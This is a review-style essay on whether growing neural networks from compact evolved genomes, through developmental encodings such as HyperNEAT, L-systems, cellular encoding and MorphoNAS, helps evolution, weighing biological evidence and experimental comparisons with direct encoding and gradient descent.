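The last figure is nearly 600,000 times the size of the genome, slightly less than the six orders of magnitude that Zador gives. The worm, by contrast, has only 302 neurons, and a list of their connections would easily fit in its genome. Individuals of the same inbred strain have largely the same wiring.

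These figures show that the human genome does not list the brain's connections, but they are not evidence that growth helps evolution. Mutating a short description can do a lot of damage. Changing one bit in a compressed computer file, for example, often ruins everything after it. The claim that growth makes mutations useful needs evidence from biology.

### From an egg to a fly's eye

The fruit fly's visual system shows how a short recipe can produce an elaborate structure. Nearly every cell in the fly carries the same roughly 13,600 genes, so cells differ mainly in which genes are active. Some genes produce proteins that can switch many other genes on or off by binding to particular stretches of DNA.

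Chemical gradients make cells in different places activate different genes. A mother fly leaves molecules at the front of the egg, which the egg uses to make a protein called Bicoid. The protein spreads backwards and becomes more dilute with distance. Genes for the head become active where the protein is concentrated, and other genes become active further back. Its concentration roughly indicates position along the whole embryo, and the genes that respond to it produce further signals that divide the body more finely.

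A fly gene called *eyeless* becomes active in part of the future head and starts the construction of an eye. *Complex Adaptations and the Evolution of Evolvability* (Wagner and Altenberg, 1996) describes an experiment in which biologists activated this gene in other parts of the body. Eyes grew on the flies' wings, legs and antennae, with corneas and cells that responded electrically to light. The gene triggers a process that many other genes carry out, rather than containing a design for an eye.

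The genome also saves space by reusing genes. The same genetic program builds each of the roughly 750 nearly identical units in a fly's eye. Evolution has reused genes on a larger scale too. Gerhart and Kirschner (2007), in *The Theory of Facilitated Variation*, report that 79 percent of mouse genes have sequences that date from before the Cambrian period, which began about 540 million years ago. Humans have only 20,000 to 25,000 genes, a few times as many as yeast.

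Next, the light-sensitive cells extend fibres into the brain. Each neuron follows its own program and responds to what it meets, without a central plan. Peter Robin Hiesinger, a neurobiologist at the Free University of Berlin, described a test of this in a podcast interview, Brain Inspired's *BI 124 Peter Robin Hiesinger* (2022). If researchers kill half the cells in part of the developing visual system early enough, the remaining cells still form a normal-looking structure. Cells that would ordinarily have died in competition with their neighbours instead survive and fill the space.

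The neurons begin to fire before the fly has seen anything. Waves of activity spread through the young brain, in humans as well as insects, and change its connections. Hiesinger counts this activity as part of the genetic program because no information has yet come from outside. Later, experience changes the wiring too, and some abilities never develop properly without the right input during an early critical period.

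Growth can therefore close the gap between gigabytes and terabytes without any hidden store of instructions, because repeated structures take little space to describe, chance determines many details that don't matter, and much of the rest comes from experience.

### One mutation, two longer legs

If a mutation makes an animal's leg bones grow longer, both legs lengthen, because the same genes build both. The muscles, blood vessels and nerves grow in response to the tissue around them, so they still fit, and the nerves still reach the muscles.

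Suppose a simulated animal has a direct encoding, with separate entries for the left leg, the right leg, the muscles and the nerves. If each entry has one chance in a thousand of changing in the right way, only one copy in a trillion gets all four changes at once. The changes can't easily accumulate one by one either, since an animal with one long leg is worse off than its parent. If the animal grew from an embryo instead, a single change with a one in a thousand chance would be enough.

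Biologists call this advantage evolvability. Kirschner and Gerhart (1998), in *Evolvability*, define it as an organism's capacity to generate heritable variation in its phenotype. Wagner and Altenberg also require some of that variation to be an improvement. They think evolvability depends on the genotype-phenotype map, which is how changes in the genotype affect the phenotype, and they find the same dependence in computing. Friedberg's mutations made his programs behave effectively at random, but Koza evolved useful programs by swapping whole branches of program trees.

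In their view, a good map is modular. A mutation may change several features that work together, such as the parts of an eye, but it rarely disturbs features with other functions. Evolution can then improve the eye without damaging the leg.

Gerhart and Kirschner's theory of facilitated variation explains how development produces such a map. They argue that since the Cambrian, animals have evolved mostly by changing when, where and how much they use a set of old components, while the components have hardly changed. Changing how the components are used is easy because of what they call weak linkage, which means that a simple signal can trigger a complex response already built into the cells that receive it.

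Their best example is the origin of the nervous system in a vertebrate embryo. In 1924 Hans Spemann and Hilde Mangold reported that a small group of cells, the organiser, causes its neighbours to form nervous tissue. The neighbouring cells can do this without instructions, but they normally block themselves with an inhibitory signal. The organiser releases substances that interfere with that signal, rather than sending detailed instructions as biologists had assumed. A mutation that moves or strengthens such a simple trigger can shift a whole complex process to a new place or time.

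When the biologist Cliff Tabin gave developing birds extra BMP4, a protein that promotes bone growth, they grew bigger beaks that worked, and their heads changed shape to match. Darwin had thought that the beaks of the Galápagos finches must have changed in very small steps, because if only the upper beak changed a lot, it would no longer fit the lower one. Kirschner (2013) points out in *Beyond Darwin* that many different mutations could have a similar effect to the extra BMP4, for instance by increasing the amount of the protein, the number of its receptors, or the rate at which cells release it. The experiment shows that development can turn one change into a coordinated set of changes, but not which mutations the finches actually had, because it altered a signal rather than a gene.

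Kirschner overstates the contrast between organisms and machines when he says that random changes either break a machine or leave it unaffected. Schulte and colleagues found that random edits to programs occasionally repair a bug. Still, none of their edits did anything like resizing a beak and reshaping the skull to fit.

### A simulation without an embryo

Selection favours whatever works now, so it is not obvious how selection could produce a genome that responds well to future mutations. Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008), in *Facilitated Variation*, tested one possible explanation, that environments change in recurring ways. For example, an animal that moves to a new habitat must still find food and avoid predators, though in different combinations and circumstances.

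They evolved small circuits of NAND gates, which Avida's programs also relied on. Each genome was a string of bits specifying the circuit's wiring, and fitness was the share of the 16 possible inputs for which the circuit gave the right answer. One goal was to output 1 if *x* and *y* differed or if *w* and *z* differed. Another was to output 1 if *x* and *y* were the same or if *w* and *z* differed. Switching between these goals reverses the right answer for eight of the 16 inputs but changes only the subgoal that compares *x* and *y*.

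Some populations faced the same goal throughout. Others faced a goal that switched every 20 generations, in runs of 100,000 generations. After a few thousand generations, the populations with changing goals could often adapt to a switch in a single generation, with one or two mutations. Populations with a constant goal needed about 12 times as many generations and five times as many mutations.

The more important test used goals that no population had met. When Parter and colleagues replaced one subgoal with an unfamiliar one, the circuits from changing environments adapted faster and won about 70 percent of direct contests. They had no advantage when the new goal was random and did not break down into subgoals in the same way. The results were weaker for RNA molecules evolved to fold into particular shapes, which did better with new combinations of familiar parts but not with an unfamiliar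 part.

The evolvable circuits also used more gates than they needed. Once the goal stopped changing and smaller circuits had even a slight advantage, the population's ability to produce useful variants declined within a few tens of generations.

This is good evidence that evolution can organise a genotype so that random changes tend to be useful. The genomes specified the circuits' wiring directly, without any growth process, so the experiment counts against the assumption that only growth can provide this benefit. It also moves some of the difficulty back to designing the fitness function, because the researchers had to choose goals that shared subgoals.

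### The genome as a product of earlier search

Baum's view of the genome as an evolved representation closely resembles that of Wagner and Altenberg, who argue that the genotype-phenotype map is under genetic control and can therefore evolve. As evidence, they note that mutant animals often vary more than normal ones. Part of this extra variation comes from genetic differences whose effects the normal genome suppresses, and breeding experiments can make a trait more or less sensitive to such differences. They admit that too little was known to judge the competing models of how modular bodies arose.

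Kirschner suggests three ways in which evolvability could arise without foresight. It may be a by-product of the body's ability to adjust during life, since a bone that can adapt to a heavier load may also adapt to a mutation. Robust development also stops many genetic differences from being lethal, so they build up in the population and give later selection more variation to act on. And evolvability may have spread because lineages that varied in useful ways filled the habitats left empty by mass extinctions. *How evolution learns to generalise* compares the process to machine learning: past selection could bias development towards promising variants, much as training on old examples prepares a model for new ones.

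If Baum is right, adding an embryo to a genetic algorithm will not be enough. Randomly written growth rules would probably respond to mutation as badly as ordinary code does. Either evolution must also find good rules, which would add to the computation the search needs, or an engineer must know enough to supply them.

### Whether growth has a shortcut

In *The Self-Assembling Brain*, Hiesinger argues that there is no quicker way to make an intelligent network than to let its information unfold through growth, which takes time and energy. He illustrates this with Rule 110, a cellular automaton like those in Wolfram's model but with only two colours. Its table has eight entries, so 8 bits define it. Yet a mathematician working with Wolfram proved in the 1990s that Rule 110 can carry out any computation, given a suitable starting row. Hiesinger infers that the only way to find out what row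 1,000 looks like is to produce all the rows before it. He thinks the same is probably true of a genome and the brain that grows from it.

The proof rules out only a general method for answering every question about what the automaton will eventually do, so particular starting rows may still have shortcuts. Hiesinger calls Rule 110 a poor model of brain development and uses it only to show how much can come from a small rule.

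A greater weakness is that predicting what a genome will grow into is a different task from building a network with similar abilities. An engineer only needs to build the network, and training may do that even if prediction is impossible. Growth also adds no information in the usual mathematical sense. For example, the rule, the starting row and the number 1,000 are enough to describe row 1,000 of Rule 110. Turning that description into a finished pattern takes time and energy and is valuable, but another process might produce an equally useful pattern.

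Hiesinger acknowledges that simulating even a crude version of development for every candidate takes orders of magnitude more computation, and in 2022 he said that the results had never beaten those of deep learning. He thought growth might prove useful for general intelligence rather than for single tasks. That is now less likely, because language models perform a very wide range of tasks without having grown from a genome.

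### Kurzweil, Myers and the length of the recipe

In 2010 the inventor Ray Kurzweil used the size of the genome to argue that reverse-engineering the brain was less daunting than it seemed. He estimated that the genome could be compressed to about 50 megabytes, and concluded that a brain simulation would not need trillions of lines of code. The developmental biologist P. Z. Myers ridiculed this, comparing it to counting the transistors in a processor and then announcing how little information it takes to create all the software that runs on it.

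Readers on LessWrong argued about whether the cell's machinery should count as part of the description. DNA does nothing by itself. Cells must copy it and make proteins from it, the proteins fold according to the laws of physics, and the embryo needs a womb.

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. This length depends on the programming language, but changing languages adds at most the length of a translator between them. In these terms, the genome is a short program in the language of living cells. Running it on a computer would also require a translator, namely a simulation of the relevant chemistry, and nobody knows how long a program that would take.

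Kurzweil's defenders replied that the genome encodes much of the machinery that reads it, and that cells pass on comparatively little other information. The womb provides nutrients and hormones that a brain needs to develop, but probably little information about how to wire one. The laws of physics are the same for an octopus, a parrot and a human, so the differences between their brains must come mainly from their genomes.

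Kurzweil's side has the stronger argument about information, at least for a newborn's brain, but this is little help to anyone trying to build one. A short program can take an enormous amount of computation to run, as a simulation of every protein in an embryo would. It can also be very hard to find, since there are 2 to the power of 400 million possible 50-megabyte files. Myers was right that knowing the length of the recipe is far from understanding the brain.

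### Innate wiring or a learning algorithm

How much of the recipe an engineer needs depends on what the recipe contains. Zador believes it contains a great deal of wiring for particular behaviours. Spiders are born ready to hunt, and a colt can walk within hours of birth. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species dig burrows like those of their biological parents. If two animals end up equally skilled, the one that is competent at birth has an evolutionary advantage over the one that needs a month to learn.

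Zador thinks the bottleneck may be helpful. The human genome could have been bigger, since the marbled lungfish's is more than 40 times as large. A small genome favours general rules that work in many situations, which may be why the brain areas for sight and hearing have similar wiring. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* likens the process to lossy compression, which keeps the important features of a file and discards detail.

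On this view, training an artificial network has to replace both evolution and the learning an animal does in its lifetime. Zador suggests that "supervised evolution" would be as good a name for it as supervised learning. According to Nautilus' *Why AI Needs a Genome* (2021), a student in his laboratory gave a network a head start by copying the wiring of about two dozen neurons from *C. elegans*. Evolution had already produced this wiring, so the student didn't have to evolve or grow it, and the network learned to swim much faster than one without it.

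The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, expects the essential part of the recipe for intelligence to be a learning algorithm that people can write themselves. He compares the genome to the source code of a machine-learning project, learning during life to training, and the adult mind to the trained model. Engineers take the place of evolution in this comparison. They can leave out whatever regulates the heartbeat or produces a fear of spiders, and they can choose their own reward function.

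Byrnes argues that automated search is best at designing algorithms that need little computation to run but are too complicated to write by hand, such as one that recognises objects in photographs. A learning algorithm, by contrast, rests on a few fairly simple principles but may run for weeks on a supercomputer, so testing millions of variants is impractical. He adds that people invented every well-known learning algorithm. AutoML-Zero slightly qualifies this claim because its search rediscovered backpropagation, though on very small problems and long after people had found it.

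Zador and Byrnes disagree about how much specific wiring general intelligence needs. The size of the genome cannot settle this, because 0.8 gigabytes could hold either a simple learning algorithm or a large collection of instincts. But an engineer could follow either of them without simulating an embryo.

### Learning from data

The main objection to the bottleneck argument is that learning can also turn a short description into a large network. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 350 gigabytes, more than 400 times the capacity of the human genome, while the code that defines and trains such a model is tiny by comparison. The training procedure derived the weights from text, so nobody had to specify them individually or grow them from a genome. Byrnes considers GPT-3 great evidence that a simple learning algorithm written by people can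 acquire a common-sense model of the world, and later models have made the case much stronger.

Defenders of the argument can reply that this takes far more data than an animal gets. Zador mentions a system trained on more than 10 million labelled examples to answer questions about images. A child who asked one question every second, day and night, would need almost four months to get that many answers. Language models also depend on human writing, which a population evolving from scratch would lack.

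Others think trained networks still suffer from the lack of development. Erden and Faltings (2025), in *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation*, compare machine learning to the evolutionary theory of the mid-twentieth century, which explained how selection changes populations but largely ignored how bodies develop. They blame the absence of developmental principles, such as weak linkage, for networks' tendency to lose old skills when they train on new tasks, and for internal structures that people can't understand or modify. They acknowledge that a network keeps its old skills if it continues to train on them alongside the new ones. They object that storing the old examples would become impractical over a long life, but this doesn't prove that learning cannot work.

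The success of learning from data shows that a small genome does not imply a need for growth. An evolutionary algorithm could search for a good learner, as AutoML-Zero did, and let it learn the details from data. The algorithm would still need mutations that improve the learner reasonably often, and development may help provide them. The bottleneck argument is therefore more convincing as the claim that a search whose genotypes grow into networks should find good networks in fewer trials than a search whose genotypes specify every connection. The computation saved would have to exceed the computation needed to simulate the growth.

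## Growing neural networks from evolved genomes: methods and tests

Since about 1990, researchers have been trying to evolve genotypes that grow into neural networks. Their methods, called developmental encodings, build the network in steps, as an embryo grows. These encodings are a type of indirect encoding, in which a short genotype describes a larger network by using each entry to specify many parts. Other indirect encodings produce the finished network at once, so researchers can ask separately whether reusing entries helps evolution and whether growth adds any further benefit.

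### A formula instead of an embryo

Kenneth Stanley proposed in 2007 that a program could skip the chemical gradients of an embryo and calculate what each part becomes directly from its position. He did this with a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), the encoding that Sharma later used in Genesis. A CPPN is a small network of mathematical functions, and the choice of functions affects the patterns it produces. Tarapore and Mouret (2015), in *Evolvability signatures of generative encodings*, note that a bell curve readily produces symmetry and a sine wave produces repetition.

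HyperNEAT, which Stanley and two colleagues published in 2009, uses a CPPN to wire a neural network. The designer first gives every neuron a pair of coordinates. To set the connection from the neuron at (*x*₁, *y*₁) to the neuron at (*x*₂, *y*₂), the program feeds the four numbers into the CPPN and takes its output as the weight:

weight = *f*(*x*₁, *y*₁, *x*₂, *y*₂)

It repeats this for every connection the designer allows. Two layers of 1,000 neurons each have a million possible connections between them, and one small function sets them all.

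Suppose *f* is a bell curve of *x*₁ − *x*₂. Neurons in the same column then have strong connections, and the weights fade as the columns get further apart. A mutation that narrows the bell curve makes all one million connections more local in one step. Weakening a single connection is much harder, because *f* would need extra terms that affect only that connection.

### Rewriting symbols

The biologist Aristid Lindenmayer introduced L-systems in 1968 to describe how plants grow. An L-system is a set of rules for replacing symbols, and a program repeatedly applies the rules to every symbol at once. In 1990 Hiroaki Kitano adapted the idea to neural networks by making each rule replace one symbol with a two-by-two block of symbols. After enough rounds, the rules produce a table of 0s and 1s showing which neurons connect.

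A network of four neurons is small enough to grow by hand. Suppose the genotype has these three rules.

| Symbol | Top row of its block | Bottom row of its block |
|---|---|---|
| S | P Q | Q P |
| P | 0 1 | 0 0 |
| Q | 0 0 | 1 0 |

Growth starts from S alone. The first round replaces it with a block of two Ps and two Qs. The second round replaces each of these letters with its own block, which gives a four-by-four table.

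| From | To neuron 1 | To neuron 2 | To neuron 3 | To neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Neuron 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Neuron 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Neuron 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neuron 1 connects to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4 and 4 back to 1, so the network is a ring. If a mutation changes the bottom row of P to 1 0, two connections appear together, from 2 back to 1 and from 4 back to 3. This resembles the mutation that lengthens both of an animal's legs. If a mutation deletes the only 1 in Q, the ring breaks in two places, but breaking it in just one place would require changing more rules.

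Genotypes of this kind can stay very short as networks get bigger. Stuy and Weddington (2026), in *L-System Genetic Encoding for Scalable Neural Network Evolution*, show that each doubling of the number of neurons adds only one level of rules, or 20 symbols in their construction. A network of 256 neurons needs 145 symbols, and one of about a million neurons needs 385.

Such a compact grammar can express only a tiny fraction of all networks. The genotypes that Stuy and Weddington evolved for 256 neurons contain about 100 letters, plus 64 numbers for the weights. There are 2²³² ways to choose the letters but 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ ways to wire 256 neurons. This restriction helps evolution if good networks are unusually common in the fraction that the grammar can express, but evolution cannot succeed if there are none.

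### Cells that divide and send signals

Frédéric Gruau's cellular encoding, from the early 1990s, is closer to an embryo. The network starts as a single cell, and the genotype is a tree of instructions that the cell follows from the top. One instruction splits the cell into two that each keep all its inputs and outputs. Another splits it so that the first daughter keeps the inputs, the second keeps the outputs, and a new connection joins them. Each daughter then follows its own branch of the tree. An instruction can return a cell to the top of the tree, so the same genotype can repeat a structure as many times as the task needs.

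Neural developmental programs replace the list of instructions with small neural networks. *Towards Self-Assembling Artificial Neural Networks through Neural Developmental Programs* (Najarro, Sudhakaran and Risi, 2023) puts a copy of the same program in every neuron. Each neuron's state is a short list of numbers. In each cycle of growth, neurons update their states using those of their neighbours, and one part of the program uses a neuron's updated state to determine whether it produces another neuron. A new neuron connects to its parent and to the parent's neighbours. Another part of the program then sets the weight of each connection from the states of the two neurons it joins. One evolved program grew a single neuron into a network of two neurons, then four, five and finally ten.

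*MorphoNAS* (Glybovets and Medvid, 2025) adds chemical signals to the growth process. It starts with one progenitor cell, which resembles a stem cell, on a grid whose opposite edges join. At each step, cells release chemicals called morphogens, which spread to nearby squares and may suppress one another. A progenitor divides if the local concentration passes one threshold set by the genome, and becomes a neuron if it passes another. Neurons extend axons towards higher concentrations, and an axon that reaches another neuron may connect to it. The connection's initial weight is *c*/(1 + *d*), where *c* is the concentration at the target and *d* is the distance, so a concentration of 0.8 at a distance of 3 gives a weight of 0.2. In one example, the network had one neuron after two steps, four neurons and six connections after ten, and ten neurons and 36 connections after 200.

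Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen published a taxonomy of such systems in 2003. They distinguished grammars, which rewrite symbols, from simulations of cell chemistry, and listed five choices that any designer of an artificial embryo must make. In MorphoNAS, those choices are as follows.

| Choice | What the designer must settle | MorphoNAS |
|---|---|---|
| Cell fate | What determines the role a cell takes | Local concentrations and thresholds in the genome |
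| Targeting | How a connection finds its destination | Axons climb a chemical gradient |
| Heterochrony | Whether mutations can change the timing of events | They can change thresholds, rates of release and the number of steps |
| Canalisation | How growth copes with disturbances | Growth has no random disturbances |
| Complexification | Whether genomes can gain genes over generations | Mutations can add morphogens |

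The row on canalisation shows a large difference from biology, where development can tolerate even the loss of many cells. If simulated embryos are never disturbed as they grow, selection does not directly favour robust growth.

### De Garis's artificial brain

Hugo de Garis made the most ambitious attempt to evolve a brain by growth. His CAM-Brain project began in 1993 at ATR, a research institute near Kyoto, and aimed to build an artificial brain of a billion neurons by 2001. Its networks grew inside a three-dimensional cellular automaton. The genotype supplied the automaton's cells with growth instructions, which directed axons and dendrites to spread from cell to cell until they met. A genetic algorithm would evolve thousands of small networks, called modules, for tasks that people had chosen. People would then connect the modules into a brain.

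Growing and testing so many candidates was too slow on ordinary computers, so the project turned to special hardware made by Michael Korkin's company Genobyte. The designers expected this machine to evolve a module in about a second and to run a brain of up to about 75 million neurons, which would control a robot kitten called Robokoneko. In 2000 de Garis moved to Starlab, a private laboratory in Brussels. Starlab went bankrupt the following year, and Robokoneko never received its planned brain. In later projects, de Garis no longer grew the modules but evolved them as ordinary neural networks.

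The money ran out before anyone could test whether thousands of evolved modules would work together, so the project doesn't show that growth cannot scale. But even with perfect hardware, people would have had to write a fitness function for each module and design the brain's overall structure. Evolution would have supplied only the small components, leaving the hardest parts of the problem to engineers.

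### Early comparisons with direct encoding

Kitano reported that matrix rewriting found good networks faster than a direct encoding and scaled better to larger networks. For several years this was the main experimental support for growing networks. In 1998 Siddiqi and Lucas repeated the comparison, but their genetic algorithm found good networks just as efficiently with a direct encoding.

Cellular encoding faced a similar challenge on a standard test in which a controller must balance two poles on a moving cart without knowing how fast anything is moving. Gruau's method needed 840,000 trials. In 2002 Stanley and Miikkulainen solved the problem in about 33,000 trials with NEAT. Its genotype lists every connection, and mutations add neurons and connections over the generations. NEAT differs from Gruau's method in other ways too, including protection for new designs, so the 25-fold gap doesn't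 measure the effect of the encoding alone. But it does show that a good search with a direct encoding could easily beat a developmental one on a small network.

The evidence for reuse is stronger. In 2011, Clune, Stanley and two colleagues compared HyperNEAT with direct encodings on three problems whose regularity they could vary. One was to make a simulated four-legged robot walk, which required the direct encoding to set 800 weights. HyperNEAT's advantage grew as the problems became more regular, because it could reuse one pattern across many connections. It struggled when a mostly regular solution needed exceptions, so the researchers let it find a pattern first and then used a direct encoding to adjust individual weights. This hybrid matched HyperNEAT on regular problems and beat it on problems with some irregularity.

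A brain probably needs both repeated patterns and individual adjustments. In the hybrid, direct mutation does roughly what learning does in an animal, and an engineer could use gradient descent instead.

### Whether indirect encodings make mutations useful

Performance on one task is a poor measure of evolvability, which development is supposed to improve. Tarapore and Mouret measured evolvability more directly by mutating evolved controllers for a simulated six-legged robot. They compared five controller designs, evolving each in 20 runs of 8,000 generations. In three of the designs, coupled oscillators moved the legs in smooth, regular waves. The fourth used a neural network wired in the style of HyperNEAT. The fifth used pattern generators that could produce a wave of any shape and restarted it whenever a foot touched the ground.

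They then made 1,000 mutated copies of the best controller from each run and recorded how much worse the robot walked and how different its gait became. The second measure, gait diversity, runs from 0, where the mutant's steps are entirely predictable from the original's, to 1, where they are unrelated.

| Controller | Encoding | Distance walked in 5 seconds | Median loss of performance after mutation | Median gait diversity |
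|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillators | Direct | 1.92 m | 11.9% | 0.33 |
| Oscillators | CPPN | 1.79 m | 12.7% | 0.36 |
| Oscillators with touch sensors | CPPN | 1.68 m | 16.6% | 0.74 |
| Neural network | CPPN | 2.93 m | 78.9% | 0.95 |
| Pattern generators | CPPN | 2.78 m | 43.1% | 0.99 |

The first two rows test the encoding most fairly because they use the same oscillators. Switching from a direct encoding to a CPPN made almost no difference. The neural network produced very different gaits after mutation, but most barely moved the robot forward.

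To test whether these measurements predicted anything, Tarapore and Mouret removed legs and let evolution continue. The pattern generators regained 85 percent of their former performance after 373 generations with one leg missing and 957 with both middle legs missing. The other four designs took at least ten times as long, with no significant difference among them. Three of those four also used CPPNs, so the encoding alone cannot explain the faster recovery. Tarapore and Mouret suggest that the pattern generators recovered faster because they combined feedback from the feet with freedom over the shape of the wave.

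The test was hard for indirect encodings to win because the directly encoded oscillators had only 23 numbers to evolve, so there was little to gain from a shorter genotype. Tarapore and Mouret also note that indirect encodings have outperformed direct ones in most published comparisons, on tasks such as designing objects and playing games.

### A large win for a grammar

The strongest recent result in favour of a growing encoding comes from Stuy and Weddington. They evolved networks of 256 neurons to steer simulated animals around a world of food and barriers. Each animal sensed the 13 cells in front of it and lived for up to 8,000 time steps, and its fitness was the amount of food it collected. Its connections could change through learning during the first 800 steps. The direct encoding was a matrix with 65,536 entries, one for each possible connection. The growing encoding, an L-system,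 filled the same matrix from a short set of rules.

A third group started with networks grown from random L-systems but then evolved them as matrices. This control tests whether the grammar helps only by supplying a better starting population. Each group had eight runs. After 1,000 generations, the researchers moved the best four populations from each group to a maze and let them evolve there for another 100. The table gives the food collected by the best animal in each population, averaged over runs.

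| Encoding | Food after 1,000 generations | Food in the maze |
|---|---|---|
| L-system | 3,802 ± 197 | 2,455 ± 176 |
| Matrix | 1,388 ± 610 | 422 ± 212 |
| Matrix, starting from L-system networks | 1,954 ± 1,178 | 1,274 ± 506 |

Every L-system population passed 2,000 units of food within 33 generations, but only four of the matrix populations ever did, the earliest at generation 151. The L-system populations also did well in the maze, collecting 2,447 units in their first generation there, so they had not merely memorised how to move in the old world. Since the control group fell far short, most of the advantage seems to come from mutating and recombining the rules rather than from a better start.

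The comparison may have been unfair to the direct encoding. Mutation rates in the runs ranged from 0.5 to 2 percent. If such a rate applied to every entry, a mutated matrix received between about 330 and 1,300 random changes, while a mutated L-system received between one and three. Few networks could still work after hundreds of unrelated changes, and a much lower rate might have suited the matrix better. Stuy and Weddington had limited computing power and could try only a few settings. Kitano also found that a grammar did better than a matrix, but that result did not hold up when others repeated the experiment. This experiment also needs to be repeated, with the mutation rate tuned separately for each encoding.

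### What growth adds

An L-system grows its table in rounds, but only the finished table matters. To test whether gradual growth itself helps, researchers need systems whose cells interact during growth, and these have produced modest results.

Glybovets and Medvid first tested whether MorphoNAS could grow networks with specified properties. They set 20 targets, each giving the number of neurons (8 to 31), the number of connections, and the number of neurons without input. Evolution met the target exactly in 341 of 400 runs, and met every target at least once. The densest networks were the hardest to grow. Only five of 20 runs met the target of 30 neurons with 232 connections. Many different networks can match the same three counts, so this was far easier than growing a specific circuit.

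They then evolved networks for CartPole, a standard task in which a controller balances a pole on a cart for up to 500 time steps. In 94 of 100 runs, the starting population of 500 random genomes already contained a perfect controller, so no evolution was needed. Glybovets and Medvid acknowledge that the task is easy and cite an earlier finding that more than 3 percent of networks with random weights can balance the pole. At that rate, a population of 500 would almost certainly include a solution. When they rewarded smaller networks, 39 percent of runs ended with six neurons, the minimum for a task with four inputs and two outputs. Because such small networks are enough, the task can't show whether growth is good at building complex structure.

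A follow-up with a better control found some benefit from growing networks. Medvid, Valenia and Glybovets (2026), in *Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks*, grew networks from 50,000 random MorphoNAS genomes and counted a network as competent if it kept the pole up for at least 200 steps on average. About 4.7 percent were competent. The researchers then built 11,810 random networks with the same numbers of neurons and connections as the competent ones, and only 0.56 percent of these were competent. The grown networks were therefore about eight times as likely to be competent. Part of the difference may come from the weights, because those in the random networks came from a different distribution. The 4.7 percent is also not far above the earlier figure for networks with random weights, although the two counts used different networks and different standards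 of success.

Medvid and colleagues also let the connections change while the network was running, as an animal's do. After each step, the weight between neurons *i* and *j* changed by

Δ*w* = *η* · *x*ᵢ · *x*ⱼ − *λ* · *w*

where *x*ᵢ and *x*ⱼ are the activities of the two neurons, *η* is the learning rate and *λ* makes weights decay. A positive *η* strengthens connections between neurons that are active together, and a negative one weakens them. With the best *η* and *λ* for each network, 93 percent of the fairly good controllers improved, and the average gain in this group was about 61 steps. But the best settings varied so much between networks that a single pair of values lost 86 percent of the gain.

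In 30 runs on each of two tasks, letting evolution choose the plasticity settings for each genome worked no better than leaving plasticity out. On a version of the second task in which part of a swinging arm suddenly became heavier, evolving the settings gave slightly worse results and took longer. Selection found wiring that could cope with the change without learning. These results weaken the case for combining growth and learning by adding both to the genome, though harder tasks might reward learning more.

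Two other experiments tried to test whether the process of growth matters apart from what it produces. In *Machine Zygote*, Saad Saoud (2026) grew simulated agents with eight modules from genomes of 102 numbers inherited from two parents. Replacing the gradual interactions between modules with a single calculation based on position did not significantly change the agents' average behaviour. The system was tiny and involved no selection, but the result fits Stanley's view that a formula can replace growth.

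The other experiment required networks to work while they grew, as a young animal's brain must. In *Learning Time-Varying Connectomes for Stable Behavior Across Development*, Fehrman, Morra and Naumann (2026) added the network's age as an input to HyperNEAT's function. One network grew from 80 to 164 recurrent neurons and another from 20 to 296, on a schedule the researchers set in advance. The tasks were to turn with moving stripes and to approach a light. Functions evolved at a single age usually failed at others, while functions evolved at just three ages often worked throughout growth. However, networks evolved only at full size got the highest scores during evolution. A slightly lower score is acceptable to Fehrman and colleagues, who want to understand how animals stay functional as they grow, but an engineer who needs only the adult network has no reason to accept it.

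### Compression by gradient descent

Some of the most impressive compact genomes did not evolve. Zador and his colleagues based an algorithm on the genomic bottleneck, in which a small "genomic" network generates the weights of a larger one. According to Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *The next evolution of AI begins with ours*, the larger network could recognise images almost as well as leading AI systems before any training of its own, and could also play video games such as Space Invaders. The algorithm still achieves far less compression than a genome does for a brain.

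Gradient descent trained the small network, so the algorithm tests whether a useful network can fit into a short description, not whether random mutation and selection could find that description. The same is true of a successor in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, 2026). Its network is a chain of identical modules, each with 20 to 80 neurons, and it has to remember a stream of bits. In the harder of two tasks, it reports whether the last *n* bits contain an odd or even number of 1s, for every *n* up to 40. The researchers added one module for each new *n*.

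With modules of 80 neurons, the connections between modules have about 243,000 weights. A generator with only three layers of 16 neurons produced all of them from the module's place in the chain and the positions of the two neurons each weight connects. For modules with fewer than 60 neurons, the generated weights also withstood random disturbance better than weights trained one by one. Hamidi and colleagues measure efficiency as the longest sequence solved per trained parameter, which favours a generator with few parameters. This measure does not account for the computation used, and some generators took a long time to make any progress.

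Najarro and colleagues also trained a version of their developmental program by gradient descent. On 8-by-8-pixel images of handwritten digits, the network reached 93 percent accuracy after growing to 98 neurons, 74 of which were input and output neurons present from the start. Further growth did not help. On a task of landing a simulated spacecraft, the score peaked at 37 neurons and then fell. Najarro and colleagues conclude that such programs must also learn when to stop growing.

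In the 2026 project CONGA (Connectome-Generating, AI-Generating Algorithm), researchers fitted a growth program to data on where axons run in the mouse brain. The program was a neural cellular automaton, in which every location applies the same small network and responds only to its surroundings. It reproduced the data better than a simple linear model without growth, but only when the researchers kept the program small. This supports Zador's suggestion that a tight limit on size favours rules closer to those in biology. It is not evidence that the resulting wiring could control behaviour, or that evolution would find such a program without a finished brain to copy.

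### Why the networks have stayed small

More than 30 years after Kitano's paper, the grown networks in recent experiments remain tiny beside those that engineers train in other ways.

| System | Size of the genotype | Size of the network | Task | Search method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural developmental program | 162 numbers | 10 neurons, 33 connections | Balancing a pole | Evolution |
| Neural developmental program | 868 numbers | 16 neurons, 78 connections | Landing a spacecraft | Evolution |
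| MorphoNAS | 54 numbers | Up to 100 neurons | Balancing a pole | Evolution |
| L-system | About 164 letters and numbers | 256 neurons | Finding food | Evolution |
| HyperNEAT with age as an input | One small function | Up to 296 recurrent neurons | Following stripes, approaching a light | Evolution |
| Modular reservoir | A few thousand numbers | About 3,100 neurons | Remembering bits | Gradient descent |

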